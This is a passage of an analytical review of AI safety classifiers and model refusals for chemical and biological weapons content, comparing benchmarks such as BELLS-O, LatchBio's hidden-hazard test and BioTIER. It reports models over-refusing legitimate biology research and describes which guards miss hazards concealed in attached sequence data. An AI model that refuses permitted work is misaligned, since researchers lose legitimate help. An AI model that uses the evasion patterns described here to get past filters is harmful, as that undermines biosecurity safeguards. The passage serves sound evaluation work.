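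Random labeling mistakes do less harm. Menon and colleagues also show that if annotators are equally likely to err in either direction on a given text, and err less than half the time, a threshold of 0.5 still gives the right decisions. This result and the formula for the learned score assume plenty of data and a flexible model. In practice, classifiers are trained on few weapons examples, so random mistakes can matter more than they do in theory. However, a guard model starts from a language model already trained on a great deal of chemistry and biology, and it may score a technical hazard higher than the training labels would justify.

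### What the model predicts

If annotators missed every kind of hazard at the same rate, a classifier trained on their labels would have a good AUC but too high a threshold. Lowering the threshold would recover misses of every kind without an unusual number of false alarms. This would fit the guard models whose F1 peaked at a threshold near 0.1, although other causes could produce the same result.

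If the annotators mostly missed technical hazards, the classifier should catch most requests that name a weapon and miss hazardous text written in neutral technical language. Lowering its threshold enough to catch that text would also cause many false alarms, including some on harmless questions about pathogens. If the classifier also missed many openly worded requests, that would be evidence against this explanation, because an annotator doesn't need to know chemistry to recognize a request for a nerve agent.

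The most informative experiment would be to have experts relabel the same training texts and then retrain the classifier. If wrong labels cause the misses, many of those misses should disappear. Extra labels from the original annotators should not help, and a larger model might reproduce their mistakes more closely. Without relabeling, wrong labels are hard to distinguish from missing examples, since a classifier that never saw technical hazards in training would probably miss them too.

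### Do experts and non-experts label differently?

No published study appears to have had crowdworkers and scientists label the same CBRN prompts, so the recognition rates of 0.4 and 0.7 are only illustrations. The closest study, by Greene and colleagues, compared 18 experienced reviewers of dual-use research with 49 synthetic biology students, who rated the risk of up to four real projects on a five-point scale.

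The students were more worried than the experts, with an average rating of 2.93 compared with 2.32. The largest gap was for a project that engineered bacteria to make psilocybin, a hallucinogen that is illegal in many countries, which students rated 3.50 and experts 1.80. Greene and colleagues suggest that the groups may have disagreed about whether making illicit drugs counts as a dual-use issue.

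These ratings look more like the false alarm caused by a familiar name than the missed protocol. But the students had biological training that most crowdworkers lack, and they read several pages of background and filled out a form that asked about possible misuse. Someone labeling a single neutral prompt gets no such warning. The students were about as confident in their ratings as the experts, so an "unsure" option like the one in NVIDIA's Aegis dataset may not help much, because it catches only the mistakes that annotators suspect they are making.

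The experts were not a reliable standard either. Their ratings varied as much as the students' did, and for two projects those ratings covered four of the five points on the scale. The experts gave their lowest average rating, 1.60, to a project that made a fungus deadlier to cockroaches. The competition's organizers regard that project as a near miss that prompted new rules. Greene and colleagues deliberately chose borderline projects, so experts would probably agree more on clear hazards.

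How much experts agree also depends on what they are asked. Researchers measure agreement with statistics such as kappa and Krippendorff's alpha, for which 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance. The PhD candidates in *SciHazard* reached an alpha of only 0.568 when they gave each answer a single score for harmfulness. When they scored separately how workable the answer was and how much it added to public knowledge, alpha rose to 0.811 and 0.768, respectively. A safe-or-unsafe label combines such considerations, so some disagreement about labels may come from weighing them differently rather than from ignorance.

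*FUSE* (2026), a framework for testing dangerous capabilities, found closer agreement on chemical and biological content. Three specialists scored 50 transcripts from tests of a model's defenses and 50 potentially harmful responses. Their scores had intraclass correlations, another measure of agreement, of 0.91 and 0.85. Agreement on the resulting verdicts was lower, with kappas of 0.71 and 0.68. Even good specialists would therefore label some texts differently.

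### How good are labels from language models?

Language models can label far more text than experts can, but they sometimes judge by wording too. Li and colleagues asked Gemini 3.1 Pro to rate harmfulness directly and compared its scores with a composite of the experts' ratings. Agreement was 0.147 on a version of kappa that penalizes large differences more heavily. The rank correlation was higher, at 0.44, so part of the disagreement came from how the model used the scale. A longer procedure with the same model, using checklists and web searches, reached a kappa of 0.774.

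The researchers then altered answers to 200 harmful questions. When they changed critical values so that the procedures would no longer work, scores from AI judges that gave a single overall rating barely changed. When they added safety disclaimers without changing the harmful content, scores from StrongReject, an existing grading method, fell by 54%. In *FUSE*, the AI judge understated the danger of defense-test transcripts most when experts considered them least safe, but its ratings of harmful responses came closer to the experts' ratings as severity increased.

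Choi and colleagues report much better results. Three language models from different developers labeled their test set, and authors with banking experience checked the financial part, with a kappa of 0.89 for prompts and 0.98 for responses. But these experts reviewed existing labels, which makes agreement more likely than labeling from scratch, and nobody with medical or legal expertise checked the other parts. The researchers had also discarded items on which no two models chose the same category.

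### What crowd studies from other fields add

Direct comparisons of crowd and expert labels come mainly from social media. In *MetaHarm*, three crowdworkers labeled each video, and their agreement was low (alpha of 0.21). Their majority vote had an AUC of 0.52 against the expert labels, barely better than guessing, while GPT-4-Turbo reached 0.70. The experts were ten communication students with extensive training in the study's definitions of harm, which included clickbait and video game play. The crowdworkers' poor results may therefore reflect a lack of instruction more than a lack of knowledge.

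Hate-speech labels are similarly inconsistent. In *An Information Retrieval Approach to Building Datasets for Hate Speech Detection*, Rahman, Murthy and colleagues (2021) also used three crowdworkers per tweet and found a kappa of 0.16. Raw agreement was 72%, and kappa tends to be low when one label is much more common than the other. In *Wisdom of the LLM Crowd* (2026), which covers posts about US elections, crowdworkers agreed less consistently than language models did, and the crowdworkers' demographic backgrounds affected their labels.

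Training seems to help. *Beyond Surface Alignment* used ten crowdworkers who passed a qualification test and received explanations of their mistakes. Agreement among them (kappa 0.47) was about the same as among the four experts (0.46). But annotators can agree on a wrong label, which is the danger with technical text.

None of these agreement figures gives a value of r for weapons content. People disagree about hate speech and clickbait largely because they draw the line in different places, but whether a protocol works is a matter of fact. The studies show that crowd labels can be unreliable, but they don't show that crowdworkers would mostly mark technical hazards as safe.

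### From labels to classifier errors

There is better evidence that classifiers pick up annotators' biases. *Directions in abusive language training data, a systematic review* (Vidgen and Derczynski, 2020) cites two studies that found bias against African-American English in classifiers trained on widely used datasets of abusive language. One of the studies confirmed that models pass on racial bias from their training data.

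A classifier can also depend on alarming words without any mislabeling. Rahman and colleagues trained one based on the language model BERT and tested it on tweets that their crowdworkers had labeled. It detected 65 of 119 hateful tweets that contained a known hate word, but only 4 of 15 that didn't. Its false-alarm rate was 17% on harmless tweets with such a word and 4% on those without. The crowdworkers had recognized all 15 hateful tweets without hate words, so mislabeling doesn't explain the misses. With only 15 tweets, though, the true detection rate for hateful tweets without hate words could be anywhere from 11% to 52%.

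Missing examples can also weaken a classifier. When Choi and colleagues removed the financial, medical and legal examples from their training data, the classifier's F1 on specialist prompts fell from 93.3% to 85.3%.

Their tests also included the defensive and permissive Aegis models, whose training labels differ on the "Needs Caution" items. On specialist prompts, the defensive version had an F1 of 82.9% and the permissive one 70.5%. On prompts from general safety benchmarks, they averaged 75.5% and 75.1%. Changing the labels on uncertain items thus made a large difference only on specialist text, as the model with text-dependent mistakes would predict. However, the defensive version probably flags more text of every kind, which alone would raise F1 on a test set with many harmful prompts. The specialist prompts were also about finance, medicine and law, not weapons.

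## Misses on openly worded weapons requests

Requests for instructions on making a named weapon should be the easiest weapons content to catch, because recognizing them requires no knowledge of chemistry or biology. In a large 2026 test, 16 of 24 systems caught at least 95% of such requests. Five missed more than 20%, including Llama Guard 4, which has a category for this content.

### The 2025 results

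Specialized classifiers looked much worse in *The Bitter Lesson of Misuse Detection* (Mariaccia, Segerie and Dorn, 2025), which presented a benchmark called BELLS. It sorts prompts by how harmful they are and by whether the writer has disguised them. The undisguised part has 990 prompts, divided equally into harmless, borderline and harmful. The harmful ones cover 11 categories, including CBRN, with 30 prompts each. Most of the prompts came from public safety datasets. GPT-4 proposed the labels, and two AI safety experts had to agree on every borderline or harmful label.

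The team tested five supervision tools, Llama Guard 4 and six general-purpose models. The general models received only a short instruction to output 1 for a harmful prompt and 0 for a benign one. All six flagged every CBRN prompt, as did NVIDIA's NeMo. Llama Guard 4 flagged 70%, Lakera Guard 63% and LangKit 20%. LLM Guard and Meta's Prompt Guard flagged none.

LLM Guard and Prompt Guard scored zero on CBRN because they look for signs of a jailbreak, a prompt written to get around a model's safeguards. A plain request for a weapon contains no such signs, so both tools let it through by design. LLM Guard caught at most 3% of the prompts in any of the 11 categories, so its zero on CBRN is not specific to weapons.

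The French research center CeSIA, where two of the three BELLS researchers work, defends the choice of tools in its *Frequently Asked Questions*, saying that a misuse filter in real use has to handle a wide range of threats. That warning is useful to a company whose only filter is a jailbreak detector, but the zeros are not evidence about classifiers that developers trained to recognize weapons content. Llama Guard 4 is such a classifier, so its nine misses in 30 are failures at the task it was trained for.

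NeMo was GPT-3.5 with an elaborate prompt in this test, so its perfect score belongs with those of the general models, not the specialized tools. It also flagged 18.9% of harmless prompts. Gemini 1.5 Pro and Mistral Large had false-alarm rates above 10%, which makes their perfect detection less impressive. GPT-4 and DeepSeek V3 caught the same 30 prompts with false-alarm rates of only 1.5% and 0.7%. Proposing the labels may have given GPT-4 an advantage that DeepSeek V3 didn't have.

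For weapons content, the case against specialized classifiers rested mainly on Lakera Guard and Llama Guard 4. With 30 prompts, the 95% intervals for their detection rates are about 46% to 78% and 52% to 83%, respectively. A system that caught all 30 probably has a true rate of at least 89%. The gap between that system and these two products is too large to be chance, but two products are a small sample of the market.

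Mariaccia and colleagues drew the broad conclusion that general ability matters more than specialized training, so developers should build their filters on strong general models. They called this the "bitter lesson" of misuse detection. They had chosen their five tools partly because an earlier benchmark, GuardBench, had not covered them. That choice left out IBM's Granite Guardian, among others.

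### How BELLS-O tested the same question

The follow-up benchmark, BELLS-O, has a much better selection of guard models. Waibl and colleagues tested 24 of their 33 systems on requests and 23 on responses. They tested the others only on disguised attacks.

Of the 100 CBRN requests, the researchers wrote 30 themselves and took 40 from existing safety datasets. The other 30 came from an uncensored language model, which generated 60 candidates. Claude Haiku 4.5 picked the best 40, and the researchers chose 30 of those by hand. A second model then paraphrased the generated requests to hide traces of the first model's style. Two of the researchers approved every request, and one of their criteria was that the harmful intent be clearly visible.

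The paraphrasing may have made some requests easier to catch. In the one CBRN example that Waibl and colleagues print, it changed a generated request about how to engineer a bacterium that causes organ failure into one about how to create a "deadly biological weapon". A classifier could flag the paraphrased version from its wording alone.

The responses are as blunt as the requests. The uncensored model answered each request under an instruction to be as harmful as possible, and another model then paraphrased the answers, which removed some remaining hedges. In this part of the test, a classifier receives both the request and the answer.

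The researchers ran nearly every system five times. The table gives average detection rates for CBRN content and false-alarm rates on the 300 harmless requests.

| System | Type | CBRN requests caught | CBRN responses caught | False alarms on requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard 8B, strict mode | Guard model | 100% | 100% | 0.0% |
| Granite Guardian 3.3 8B | Guard model | 99% | 99% | 0.3% |
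| Qwen3Guard 0.6B, strict mode | Guard model | 99% | 95% | 0.7% |
| Nemotron Safety Guard v3 | Guard model | 98% | 97% | 0.1% |
| Lakera Guard | Commercial service | 98% | 100% | 20.3% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | Guard model | 97% | 98% | 0.0% |
| WildGuard | Guard model | 97% | 92% | 0.3% |
| omni-moderation | Moderation API | 88% | 84% | 2.3% |
| Llama Guard 4 | Guard model | 77% | 95% | 2.0% |
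| ShieldGemma 2B | Guard model | 58% | 22% | 0.0% |
| Azure AI Content Safety | Moderation API | 51% | No result | 1.7% |
| gpt-oss-120b | General model | 99% | 99% | 0.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | General model | 99% | 99% | 0.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | General model | 99% | 97% | 0.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | General model | 94% | 97% | 0.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | General model | 75% | 100% | 0.0% |
| gpt-oss-20b | General model | 67% | 87% | 0.2% |

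The mean detection rate across all systems was 90.5% for requests and 93.4% for responses. Five weak results pull down the mean for requests, so the median, about 97%, better represents a typical system.

CBRN was one of the easiest categories. Only requests about harm to minors had a higher mean, by 0.1 percentage points. The hardest category, which covers cheating, plagiarism and spam, had a mean of 65.7%.

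### Why the 2025 conclusion no longer holds

Specialized and general systems now do about equally well on weapons requests, with medians of 97.4% for the 15 specialized systems and 96.8% for the nine general ones. Results were also close across all harm categories combined, where Qwen3Guard 8B caught 94.9% of harmful requests and gpt-oss-120b caught 93.5%, a difference that was not statistically significant. The specialized systems were about five times faster. General systems did better on disguised requests, where most specialized systems either missed more or raised far more false alarms.

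Better technology explains only part of the change since 2025. WildGuard, which dates from 2024, before the BELLS tests, caught 97% of the CBRN requests. If Mariaccia and colleagues had included it, their results for specialized tools would probably have been quite different.

Only Llama Guard 4 and Lakera Guard have CBRN results in both BELLS and BELLS-O. Llama Guard 4's detection rate rose from 70% in BELLS to 77% in BELLS-O, a difference well within sampling error. Lakera Guard's rose from 63% to 98%, but the share of harmless requests it flagged also rose, from 10.1% to 20.3%. The benchmarks use different harmless prompts, so the false-alarm rates aren't strictly comparable, but some of Lakera Guard's improvement may come from flagging more requests of all kinds.

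Model size made little difference. The smaller Qwen3Guard caught 99% of the requests with 0.6 billion parameters, a twentieth of Llama Guard 4's 12 billion. A model that small probably has far less knowledge of chemistry and biology than a large one. Like an annotator, a classifier therefore seems to need little technical knowledge to recognize openly worded requests.

### Why some systems still miss open requests

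Some of the weak systems may have no category that fits these requests. Azure AI Content Safety caught at least 88% of the requests involving hate speech, sexual content, self-harm and harm to minors, but only 7% of those about hacking and 13% of those about privacy violations. It caught 51% of the CBRN requests, probably because its policy covers weapons only indirectly. The 51% figure comes from a single run.

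Yet a missing category isn't always a serious handicap. OpenAI's omni-moderation has no CBRN category and caught 88% of the requests, while Llama Guard 4 has one and caught 77%. Their intervals overlap, so omni-moderation may not be better, but Llama Guard 4's misses show that a dedicated category doesn't guarantee good detection.

Llama Guard 4 missed 23 requests but only five of the matching responses. It can evidently detect weapons content, so an inability to identify the subject probably doesn't explain most of the missed requests. The definition of its weapons category may contribute, since it is worded for responses, and a question on its own doesn't clearly "enable" the creation of a weapon. Meta may also have tuned the model to avoid false alarms, a preference that CeSIA suspects is common among developers of commercial filters.

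Each response in the test belongs to one of the 100 requests, so a company that used Llama Guard 4 to check both the request and the answer would miss at most five of the pairs. Real answers may be less blunt than the ones in the test, though.

Claude Haiku 4.5 shows the same pattern, scoring 75% on requests and 100% on responses. The instruction may be partly responsible, since every general model received only a single short question about whether the text was harmful. When Waibl and colleagues gave the models a longer description of the task, accuracy on the whole request set rose from 74.5% to 84.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 but fell from 93.9% to 86.1% for GPT-5.2. No single instruction was best for every model, so a low score doesn't necessarily mean a model can't recognize the content.

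Waibl and colleagues counted a block by a model's provider as a detection, so Anthropic's separate filters may account for some of the Claude models' detections. Haiku 4.5 also helped select the generated requests, and it caught 19.6 percentage points more of those than of the other requests, averaged over all categories. Its score would probably have been lower if another model had made the selection.

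ShieldGemma's results are harder to interpret. It caught 58% of CBRN requests and 52% of requests involving physical harm, but only 4% of those about sexual content, one of the four subjects its developers trained it to detect. *Benchmarking Open-Source Safety Guard Models* (Harsh, Sarmah and Pasquali, 2026) reports that the same 2-billion-parameter version caught 64% of sexual content. The prompts differ, but a gap this large suggests that the two teams also set up the model differently.

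ShieldGemma checks text against a policy in its input. The BELLS-O results would make sense if the model had applied mainly its policy on dangerous content. This wouldn't explain the missed weapons requests, because that policy is the one that applies to them, but the threshold might. In *SEA-SafeguardBench*, the larger ShieldGemma 9B did best at a threshold well below the usual one, so the smaller model may also have scored many of the missed requests just under the cutoff.

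### How much depends on the test itself

Small scoring decisions can change detection rates as much as the choice of classifier. Qwen3Guard labels content safe, controversial or unsafe. Its 100% detection rate on CBRN requests comes from strict mode, which treats controversial content as harmful. In loose mode, which treats it as safe, the larger model's detection rate across all harm categories falls from 94.9% to 82.3%. Waibl and colleagues give no loose-mode figure for CBRN alone.

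The guard model ThinkGuard scored nine points higher than in an earlier run, mostly because the researchers had changed how their software ran the models and read their verdicts. The general model gpt-oss-20b gave a usable verdict on an average of only 1,124 of the 1,400 requests, and its 67% detection rate on CBRN requests excludes those it didn't judge. The effective rate would be lower if a company's software let unjudged requests through.

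Across all harm categories, every one of the 24 systems caught a larger share of the requests from existing datasets than of those the researchers wrote. The median gap was about 11 percentage points, although for gpt-oss-20b it was only 0.1. Llama Guard 4 caught 81% of the existing requests and 52% of the new ones.

Developers may have trained their classifiers on the public datasets or on similar text, which would make those requests easier to classify. The two groups also cover slightly different subjects, since the researchers wrote no requests about harm to minors. No such breakdown exists for CBRN. If the same gap exists there, classifiers do worse on new requests than the published rates indicate.

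The false-alarm rates in the table probably understate how often false alarms would occur in scientific use, because the 300 harmless requests are everyday ones from many areas. A filter that flagged every mention of nerve agents or anthrax would do well on this test, since it would catch many of the weapons requests and flag few of the harmless ones, but it would also flag a toxicologist's legitimate questions about those agents.

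The requests are also short, direct and almost all in English. The results may not carry over to long documents or to other languages.

### What larger benchmarks leave out

Several recent comparisons of guard models are much larger than BELLS-O, but their main results don't include a separate figure for weapons. Harsh and colleagues tested 14 guard models on 79,331 samples in eight categories: violence, hate speech, self-harm, sexual content, harassment, profanity, threats and health misinformation. They classed terrorism and weapons as security rather than safety issues and removed those items from the BeaverTails data.

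Some weapons content may remain in their samples. HarmBench, another of their sources, includes requests about chemical and biological weapons, and the researchers don't list these among the groups they removed. They kept 103 HarmBench items. Qwen3Guard 4B and WildGuard caught all of them, and Llama Guard 4 caught 92%. If the 103 items include weapons requests, these totals don't show their detection rate separately.

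Overall scores on such benchmarks are a poor guide to how well a classifier catches weapons requests. In the test by Harsh and colleagues, gpt-oss-safeguard-20b caught only 25% of unsafe content and ranked second to last, but in BELLS-O it caught 97% of CBRN requests and 89% of all harmful ones. About 85% of the samples in the Harsh test came from RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of web text, and the researchers labeled them with automatic toxicity scores. A classifier designed to detect dangerous requests generally isn't expected to flag rude sentences from web pages, so many of its misses there reflect a different definition of unsafe content.

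A third benchmark fits the BELLS-O results better. In *TRACE*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested 18 guard models on prompts from nine risk categories, labelled by a majority vote of three language models. gpt-oss-safeguard-20b had an F1 of 87.0%, Qwen3Guard 8B 88.4%, Llama Guard 4 66.5% and ShieldGemma 2B 49.4%. This is roughly the order in which these models rank on CBRN requests in BELLS-O. The scores support that ranking, but they don't give a miss rate for openly worded weapons requests, because they combine all nine categories and include disguised prompts.

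Other results show how much a classifier's coverage matters. *GUARDSET-X* (Kang, Chen et al., 2025) tested 19 classifiers on cases built from more than 150 real policies in eight areas, which include finance, education and cybersecurity but not weapons. OpenAI's omni-moderation caught 46.9% of the unsafe content about cybersecurity but only 0.1% of that about code generation. Across all 19 classifiers, misses were generally more common than false alarms.

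Hu (2026), in *Safety-Flag*, compared four dedicated guard models with general models on the same items from seven benchmarks. The guard models raised fewer false alarms, but several missed more harmful content outside the areas their documentation covers. Both results fit the idea that classifiers miss much harmful content because their policies don't include it. On CBRN requests, a policy gap could explain Azure's 51%, but not Llama Guard 4's 77%.

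### Chemical weapons on their own

BELLS and BELLS-O both treat CBRN as a single category, and none of the other comparisons reports chemical requests separately, so it is impossible to tell whether a classifier detects all four kinds of weapon equally well. Suppose 25 of the 100 requests in BELLS-O were about chemical weapons. Omni-moderation missed 12 requests in total, and anywhere from none to all of those could be among the 25, so its detection rate for chemical weapons could be anywhere from 52% to 100%.

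Results on chemical and biological requests can be expected to differ. Many toxic chemicals have ordinary industrial uses, so a request may name one without naming a weapon, while the names of the best-known pathogens are more alarming on their own. Classifiers have also been tested specifically on biology, including with real research data attached to the request, but there is no comparable public test for chemistry.

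BELLS-O separates conventional weapons from CBRN and groups them with violence and instructions for injuring people. The mean detection rate for that category was 90.1% on requests and 95.3% on responses, close to the figures for CBRN. Llama Guard 4 again did better on responses (94%) than on requests (87%). Its difficulty with requests therefore extends beyond CBRN content, although the gap is larger for CBRN.

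## Biology tests that pair hidden hazards with legitimate research

Guard models that catch nearly every openly worded weapons request catch far fewer requests when the hazard is in the scientific content rather than the wording. In an August 2026 test of six guard models on biology tasks, Llama Guard 4 caught the most hidden hazards, 76%, but also flagged 55% of the legitimate research. Tests of complete AI systems give very different estimates of how much legitimate biology the safeguards block, partly because researchers disagree about which work counts as legitimate.

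### Six guard models on 73 tasks

In *Open Source Classifiers Do Not Stop AI Bioweapon Generation*, LatchBio, which sells software for biological research, tested safety classifiers on 33 tasks that conceal a hazard and 40 routine research tasks. The hazardous requests read like ordinary lab work, and only the attached data reveals the danger. In one published example, the user asks for advice on producing a protein, and the attached sequence encodes a toxin.

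Guard models can't open files or run analysis software, so LatchBio pasted the data, including DNA sequences, into the text. Each guard judged every task three times, and the majority verdict counted. LatchBio gave gpt-oss-safeguard and Shieldstral a biosecurity policy that explicitly covered hidden hazards. The other four guards applied their own categories.

| Guard model | Hidden hazards caught | Routine tasks flagged |
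|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 4 | 76% (25 of 33) | 55% (22 of 40) |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | 24% (8 of 33) | 28% (11 of 40) |
| Nemotron | 9% | 12% |
| Qwen3Guard | No figure | 35% (14 of 40) |
| WildGuard | No figure | 28% (11 of 40) |
| Shieldstral, strictest threshold | 24% | More than half |

A guard that passed all 73 tasks would be right about the 40 routine ones (55%). Llama Guard 4, the most accurate of the six guards, was right about 43 (59%), and gpt-oss-safeguard was right about 37 (51%). LatchBio reports an accuracy of roughly 28% for Nemotron, but the rates in the table imply about 52%.

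The detection rate minus the false-alarm rate is more informative than accuracy, because it is zero for a guard that flags everything or nothing and close to zero for one that flags at random. For Llama Guard 4 the difference is 21 percentage points, with a 95% interval from about −1 to 40, so the test doesn't quite rule out that it flags both kinds of task equally often. For gpt-oss-safeguard and Nemotron the difference is about −3 points, because they flagged a slightly larger share of the routine tasks than of the hazardous ones.

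Shieldstral outputs a score, so LatchBio could try every threshold. The AUC was 0.41, below the 0.5 expected from guessing, and the average score was 0.005 for hazardous tasks and 0.072 for routine ones. LatchBio concludes that the ranking is backwards, but with 73 tasks, random scores would produce an AUC at least this far from 0.5 about one time in five. The safer conclusion is that Shieldstral's scores held no useful information about these hazards.

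Detection fell most for gpt-oss-safeguard, which caught 97% of the openly worded CBRN requests in BELLS-O but only 24% of these hidden hazards, even with a policy written for them. A suitable policy is therefore not enough to ensure detection. Llama Guard 4's detection rate barely fell, from 77% to 76%, but the categories it cited suggest that it seldom recognized the hazard.

### What the guards reacted to

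Llama Guard 4 returned its weapons category, S9, 34 times on routine tasks and only 3 times on hazardous ones. These figures must count single runs, with 120 on routine tasks and 99 on hazardous tasks. A developer who acted only on S9 would have caught about 3% of the hazardous runs and blocked about 28% of the routine ones. The routine tasks that triggered S9 included work on an Ebola vaccine and an analysis of drug resistance in influenza.

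When Llama Guard 4 did catch a hazard, it usually labeled it "Code Interpreter Abuse". LatchBio suspects it was reacting to the presence of a script or a sequence file. Other guards also chose categories unrelated to the task. Qwen3Guard labeled a mosquito project for malaria control "Sexual Content" and a family tree of flu viruses "Jailbreak".

The routine tasks that the most guards flagged all carry the name of a disease or a pathogen. Five of the six guards flagged each of these four:

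- a toolkit for engineering *Salmonella* genomes
- a gene drive against malaria, meaning an inherited change designed to spread through wild mosquitoes
- a DNA construct for a mouse model of multiple sclerosis
- a study of how a meningitis virus binds to cells

Four of the six guards flagged a diagnostic test for Ebola. LatchBio suggests that the guards associate such names with danger whatever the task. The multiple sclerosis case supports this explanation because the disease isn't infectious and has no connection with weapons. But LatchBio did not rerun the tasks with the names removed, and some of the flags may have had another cause. Gene drives, for instance, are a well-known dual-use technology.

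gpt-oss-safeguard writes out its reasoning before it gives a verdict. It mentioned dual-use risks in most runs, but it argued its way to a benign reading in 84% of the runs on hazardous tasks. In one of them it accepted a gene-editing design as ordinary crop improvement without analyzing the sequence. Its reasoning had a median length of 343 words when it caught a hazard and 141 when it missed one. On routine tasks, the median was 321 words for wrong verdicts and 202 for correct ones. LatchBio speculates that longer reasoning uncovers hazards but also lets the model talk itself into false alarms. A simpler reading is that gpt-oss-safeguard writes more whenever it flags something.

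Some of WildGuard's errors may have come from failing to produce a verdict. When given long stretches of sequence data, it sometimes repeated the same line over and over or output made-up DNA letters instead.

These results are weak evidence about who labeled the guards' training data. As LatchBio acknowledges, most of the developers built their guards for general harms, not for analyzing sequences. Even a virologist would often need a database search to identify an unnamed sequence, so expert labels alone would probably not have prevented many of the misses. The task writers also designed the hazards to get past superficial screening, so a low detection rate is partly a result of the test's design. LatchBio also has a commercial interest in the subject. According to *Latch Biosecurity*, the company offers audits and red-teaming of AI models and identity checks on AI labs' customers.

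### Complete AI systems on the same tasks

LatchBio drew its 73 tasks from a larger benchmark. *BioSecBench-Refusal* (Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues, 2026) introduced that benchmark in July, and several of the researchers work at LatchBio. Fourteen experts wrote its 107 tasks: 61 routine ones adapted from published studies and 46 that conceal a hazard. The researchers tested 16 configurations, each combining a model with a harness, the software that lets the model open files and run tools.

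Refusal rates ranged from 7% to 74% on routine tasks and from 1% to 62% on hazardous ones. Nearly every configuration refused routine tasks more often than hazardous ones, and the gap widened as the biosafety level of the work rose from 1 to 3. The Claude Opus models had the highest refusal rates on both kinds of task.

In most configurations, the provider's filter caused more refusals than the model did. For GPT-5.5, OpenAI's filter blocked 40% of the routine tasks and the model refused another 4%. The filter acts first, so nobody knows how many of the blocked tasks GPT-5.5 would have refused on its own. The split is less certain for Claude because Wintermute and colleagues counted every response with the stop reason "refusal" as a block by the provider. If that stop reason is as ambiguous for the older Claude models as it is for Fable 5, the provider's reported share is an upper limit.

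The researchers also asked the systems to judge whether each task was acceptable rather than carry it out. GPT-5.5 and Grok refused 14.5% to 19.6% of the hazardous tasks, up from 13%. But with one harness, GPT-5.5 also refused 20% of the routine tasks. Telling the model to look for risks may have made it more suspicious in general without making it much better at finding hazards.

Across the 16 configurations, refusal rates on routine and hazardous tasks had a 0.91 correlation. Wintermute and colleagues take this as a sign that the wording of a request triggers both kinds of refusal. The correlation alone is weak evidence for that, because it would be 1 if every system refused hazardous tasks exactly twice as often as routine ones, even though each would still distinguish them to some degree. The configurations also aren't independent, since eight of the 16 use Claude models. The stronger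 evidence is that the systems refused routine tasks more often than hazardous ones, although the routine tasks contain more alarming words and are less dangerous.

Hidden hazards can be detected, as a later test by LatchBio shows. On the same benchmark, Grok 4.6 refused more than half of the hazardous tasks and answered more than half of the routine ones, whichever harness it used. No other model in LatchBio's tests did both. Nearly all of Grok 4.6's refusals came from the model's own reasoning rather than a filter. Earlier versions of Grok 4.6 had done worse, so the result applies only to the version available at the time.

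### BioTIER and direct questions

False alarms were much rarer in a benchmark of direct questions from SecureBio, a biosecurity organization. *BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026) tested 52 models ten times on each of 542 questions written by 15 experts with PhDs. A public chatbot should refuse 398 of the questions, 249 about potentially catastrophic harm and 149 about dual-use research that verified scientists could have access to. It should answer the other 144.

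Most models answered more than 98% of the benign questions. Refusal rates on the hazardous questions varied far more, from 5.6% for DeepSeek-V3.1 to 96.4% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Sonnet 4.6 also answered the fewest benign questions, 76.3%, followed by Claude Opus 4.7 with 78.7%. The benign questions these two models refused were mostly borderline, on subjects such as virology, biosafety and basic facts about bioweapons. Marshall and colleagues conclude that the models are too strict on borderline questions but do not block biology in general.

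Almost all of the 52 models answered questions from one group of hazardous questions, and most answered every question in it. The group made up 42–45% of the hazardous questions that the four strictest models answered. Marshall and colleagues withhold its subject. Ten developers are unlikely to have made the same random labeling mistakes, so it is more plausible that their policies all omit the subject or that they consider it less dangerous than SecureBio does.

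Repeat tests on July 2 came close to measuring the effect of adding a filter. Gemini 3.1 Pro refused 73.5% of hazardous questions, up from 45.5% in the first run, while the rate at which it answered benign questions changed by no more than about 2 percentage points. Google's separate safeguards accounted for nearly all of its refusals in the second run and none in the first. A provider's filter can therefore catch many more hazards on direct questions with few extra false alarms. Over the same period, GPT-5.5's refusal rate on hazardous questions fell by 15 points and Grok 4.20's by 12, so a published score can be out of date within weeks.

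Marshall and colleagues scored only whether a model gave the requested information, not whether the information was correct or useful. Several AI companies helped pay for the benchmark's development, but the researchers state that funders had no role in the questions or the analysis.

### RefusalBench and matched prompts

*RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) contains 47 sets of three prompts about computational protein design. The prompts in each set describe the same task and differ only in the target protein. The benign prompt targets a human protein, and the borderline prompt targets one from a dangerous pathogen, such as the tuberculosis bacterium. The third prompt, labeled dual-use, targets a toxin or a protein from one of the most tightly controlled pathogens.

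In May 2026, 19 models each received the prompts five times. On average, they refused 20.0% of the benign prompts, 33.6% of the borderline ones and 41.8% of the dual-use ones. Claude Opus 4.7 refused 76.6% of the benign prompts, up from 33.3% for Opus 4.6. Both versions refused every dual-use prompt, so the newer version's extra refusals of benign prompts did not improve detection. Grok 4.20 best separated benign from dual-use prompts, refusing 3.0% of the benign ones and 81.7% of the dual-use ones.

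Across the 19 models, refusal rates on benign and dual-use prompts have a correlation of about 0.79, even though 18 of the models refused dual-use prompts more often than benign ones. A high correlation therefore doesn't show that a system fails to distinguish benign from dual-use prompts.

A separate set of 15 prompts asked openly for harmful optimization. Gemini 3.1 Pro refused 96% of these but only 17% of the dual-use prompts. NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Super refused 89% and 7%, respectively. These gaps resemble the one between BELLS-O and LatchBio's guard test. However, many of the dual-use prompts describe work that a legitimate laboratory might do, so answering them is not always a mistake.

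### Why the results differ

The disagreement persists among six models that appear in both BioTIER and RefusalBench. The table compares their refusal rates, using BioTIER's first run and RefusalBench's benign and dual-use prompts.

| Model | Benign, BioTIER | Benign, RefusalBench | Hazardous, BioTIER | Dual-use, RefusalBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 21% | 77% | 96% | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 24% | 32% | 96% | 100% |
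| GPT-5.5 | About 2% or less | 58% | 67% | 88% |
| Grok 4.20 | 2–5% | 3% | 80% | 82% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | About 2% or less | 4% | 46% | 17% |
| Kimi K2.6 | About 2% or less | 92% | Under 30% | 95% |

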